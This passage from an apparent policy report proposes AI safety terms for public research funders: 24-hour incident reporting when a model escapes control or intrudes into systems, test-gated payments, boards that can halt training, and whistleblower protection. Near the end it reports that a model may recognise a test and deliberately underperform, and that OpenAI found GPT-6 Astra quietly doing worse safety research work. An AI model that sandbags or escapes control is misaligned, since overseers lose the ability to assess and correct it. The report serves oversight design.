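> The team will tell the agency within 24 hours of learning that a model has injured someone, entered a system without permission or escaped the team's control. Within 72 hours, it will report any near miss, an event that could easily have had one of these results. These duties apply before and after release, and the team will include them in its contracts with subcontractors and testers. In the first report, the team need only describe what happened and what it has done about it. The team will suspend the work that led to the incident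 until the agency agrees it can resume, and will send a full account within 15 days. The agency will pass both reports to the government's AI testing body and publish a summary within 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from reporting a danger to a public authority.

The deadlines are close to those in the American state laws, so a larger developer would not need a second reporting system. The clause would also cover a harmless break-in during testing at a start-up below the legal thresholds. Its final sentence would stop a company from using a confidentiality clause, or California's exception for conflicting federal contracts, as a reason not to report.

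### How the clauses would fit each agency

ARIA could put both clauses into its funding agreements under its existing powers. The AI Security Institute is the obvious evaluator because it already has a collaboration agreement with ARIA. ARIA would have to exempt safety reports from its usual confidentiality terms. FOI law would apply to any report the institute held. The National Audit Office already has access to ARIA's projects, but its auditors would need technical help to judge the quality of a test.

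In a SPRIND challenge, the tests fit best at the end of each stage, when the jury decides who continues. The jury could read the evaluator's report alongside its usual evidence. Testing all ten teams in the first stage of the frontier AI competition would be excessive given the small budgets, so SPRIND could start with the six in the second stage. It would have to apply the same terms to every team and get the teams' agreement to add them to contracts already signed. The incident clause would also ensure that SPRIND heard about the difficulties it must report to the research ministry.

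An other transaction agreement gives officials the most room to write these terms. DARPA could make the safety tests part of the definition of a successful prototype, which a company has a strong reason to meet because success can lead to a production deal. The agreement must also state that the government can halt the work. If the money goes through a consortium manager, the manager has to copy the clauses into its agreement with the company, and DARPA should check that this happens. GSA's June draft offered a model for this, with separate terms for each kind of supplier, as Letson and colleagues describe. The agreement could also grant access to the records of start-ups that fall outside GAO's usual audit right.

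### Money that follows the tests

Agencies that already pay in stages can add a safety test with little delay. The second stage of SPRIND's competition lasts about eight months, so a three-week test would take up less than a tenth of it, even if the team stopped all other work. The team could also prepare for the next stage during the test, as vaccine makers did in 2020.

Computing costs are a harder problem, because most of them come before there is a finished model to test. An agency could pay for a small version first and release money for larger ones as results arrive. Companies have set their own intervals for testing as they scale up. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that, as of 2025, OpenAI tested again after each doubling of effective computing power, a measure that takes better algorithms into account. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold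 increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. A team scaling up a hundredfold would reach six testing points under the doubling rule and three under the fourfold rule.

The alternative is to pay first and demand the money back if something goes wrong. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, a company that breaks the rule on working with certain foreign organisations may have to repay the whole subsidy. This can work with a large chipmaker, but a start-up that has spent its grant on computing power may have nothing to return, so withholding the next payment works better for small teams.

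### A board with power to halt

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper contains the most detailed design for an outside board. The design is for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but asks how to reduce the risks if it does.

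Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority. Before training, after training, before internal use and before any expansion of a model's access, the project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Approving the safety case would require a supermajority of the board. Any member of staff could also halt a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop a production line by pulling a cord.

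Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the design would be slow. Nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so long pauses would be likely. Staff could also abuse the power to halt, so Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting them request a pause but not order one. Such a board might suit a national project worth billions, but it would be excessive for a £10 million grant.

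Smaller projects could copy the independent monitoring boards used in vaccine trials. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial over a safety concern and still produced an authorised vaccine. An agency could set up such a board now and promise in its agreements to stop payments if the board advised it. To stop the work itself, each team would have to agree by contract to stop when told to, or a new law would have to require it.

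A board matters most for a crash programme, because political pressure to finish is strongest there. In 2024, a US congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, also argued for a crash programme. An AI version of Operation Warp Speed would have no equivalent of the FDA.

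Other proposals would apply the urgency to safety or security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would bring the heads of the leading companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety protocols. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster innovation, wants a national sprint to protect AI systems from the most capable foreign hackers. According to a separate report from the institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow, or "pace", automated AI research through international coordination.

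### Secret work

A public register cannot describe a classified project, so someone with a security clearance has to review the project instead. In the United States, the congressional defence and intelligence committees can already do this, and Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed regular classified reports to Congress on model testing. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are MPs and peers, sees secret material but was set up to oversee the intelligence agencies. Parliament would probably have to extend the committee's remit to cover secret work at ARIA.

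A committee of politicians with security clearance would need its own cleared technical advisers, because clearance does not enable them to judge an AI model. The committee also could not warn the public about classified programs. The public learned only from the press that parts of Total Information Awareness had continued in secret.

Accident reports can be both secret and fast. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings, and within a year it had cut the average time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

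### Protection for people who speak up

The team's own engineers are the most likely to notice a danger first. US law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about the risks, and mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that reporting would make a catastrophe less likely. An employer could also dispute whether the law covers work under an other transaction agreement.

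British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, whereas German law mainly protects reports of law-breaking and so may not cover a warning about a dangerous model that is still legal before release. Agencies can fill some of these gaps by contract, for example by forbidding retaliation and giving staff a named contact outside the company, but only legislation could give employees a dependable right to sue. Most of the frameworks that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares include whistleblower protection, so companies are probably familiar with it.

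Some US agencies also have a formal way to settle technical disagreements. When an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises a technical objection, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews it, and the employee can appeal. A similar process would suit a funder such as ARIA, where a programme director and an adviser might disagree about whether a project is safe.

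### Exemptions that expire

An expiry date forces legislators to review an exemption again. But Congress removed the end date from DARPA's trial authority to use other transaction agreements, which suggests renewal can become routine, especially if nobody has collected reliable evidence.

The German approach may be better because SPRIND's law set deadlines for two evaluations and required the government to consider changing the law after the second. Legislators could also let an exemption lapse unless they renewed it after an independent evaluation. Existing agreements would have to keep their terms, or companies might avoid signing long ones as the expiry date approached. For ARIA, a sensible expiry date would be February 2032, when ministers first gain the power to dissolve the agency.

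Supporters of new AI rules sometimes propose that the rules expire, rather than the exemptions. A federal blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in August would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did nothing, a safeguard would end, whereas letting an exemption expire would restore one.

### The case against

The most common objection is that conditions drive companies away. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, warned that GSA's clause might have a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. The coalition argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors use a model somebody else built, so they cannot inspect it, change it or make its developer answer questions. It wanted protection for contractors whose supplier refused to cooperate.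 PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called it unworkable to pass duties on to developers who publish their model weights. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to parts of the draft.

These are predictions by companies with an interest in lighter terms, and the clause has been in force for less than two months. But the point about control is sound. The model clauses above avoid most of the problem because they apply to teams that train their own models. They would be a poor fit for ARIA's cybersecurity projects, where teams may build on a commercial model whose internals they cannot access.

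A talented team might also turn down an agency's money and find an investor who asks for less. SPRIND faces this risk because it competes with much richer private investors. Agencies can reduce it by paying for the tests and keeping the first reports short. GSA also made concessions after hearing from industry. Its March draft banned all foreign-made AI components, but its June draft allowed incidental ones that posed no security risk.

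Critics also say that the tests are not good enough to decide anything, and no universal ones exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse warned in 2025 that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly to hide its abilities, and OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on some safety research. This is a strong argument against letting a single score decide whether a model is safe, but a weaker one against testing, because a test can reveal a danger even if it cannot prove there is none.

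The shortage of experts is harder to address. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had struggled even to set criteria for choosing an AI supplier. SPRIND has similar gaps, and the AI Security Institute's budget is flat. If every agency added a testing clause at once, the evaluators might not keep up, and agencies would then have to wait beyond the three-week limit.

Standard contract clauses would help a little, because agencies would not each have to write their own. Officials told GAO that they had worked out on their own how to buy AI and would welcome terms that other agencies had already vetted. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested drawing on the national laboratories, academics and independent research groups. Agencies could also limit full tests to their largest and riskiest projects.

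Another risk is that officials could use conditions for purposes other than safety. GSA's June draft barred models from refusing tasks because of a supplier's discretionary policies, a rule that could weaken the supplier's safety limits. It also allowed officials to end a contract if a supplier broke the government's "Unbiased AI Principles", which require models to be truthful and nonpartisan. Officials would decide how to interpret those requirements. Carson's letter proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a dispute with the company, as the Defense Department was with Anthropic.

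Unwritten conditions can be worse than written ones because companies cannot plan for them. In its August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, officials were doing it without a licensing law, since the June executive order ruled out compulsory approval. With a clause that names the tests and sets a 15-day limit, a company knows before it signs what it will have to do and how long it will wait.
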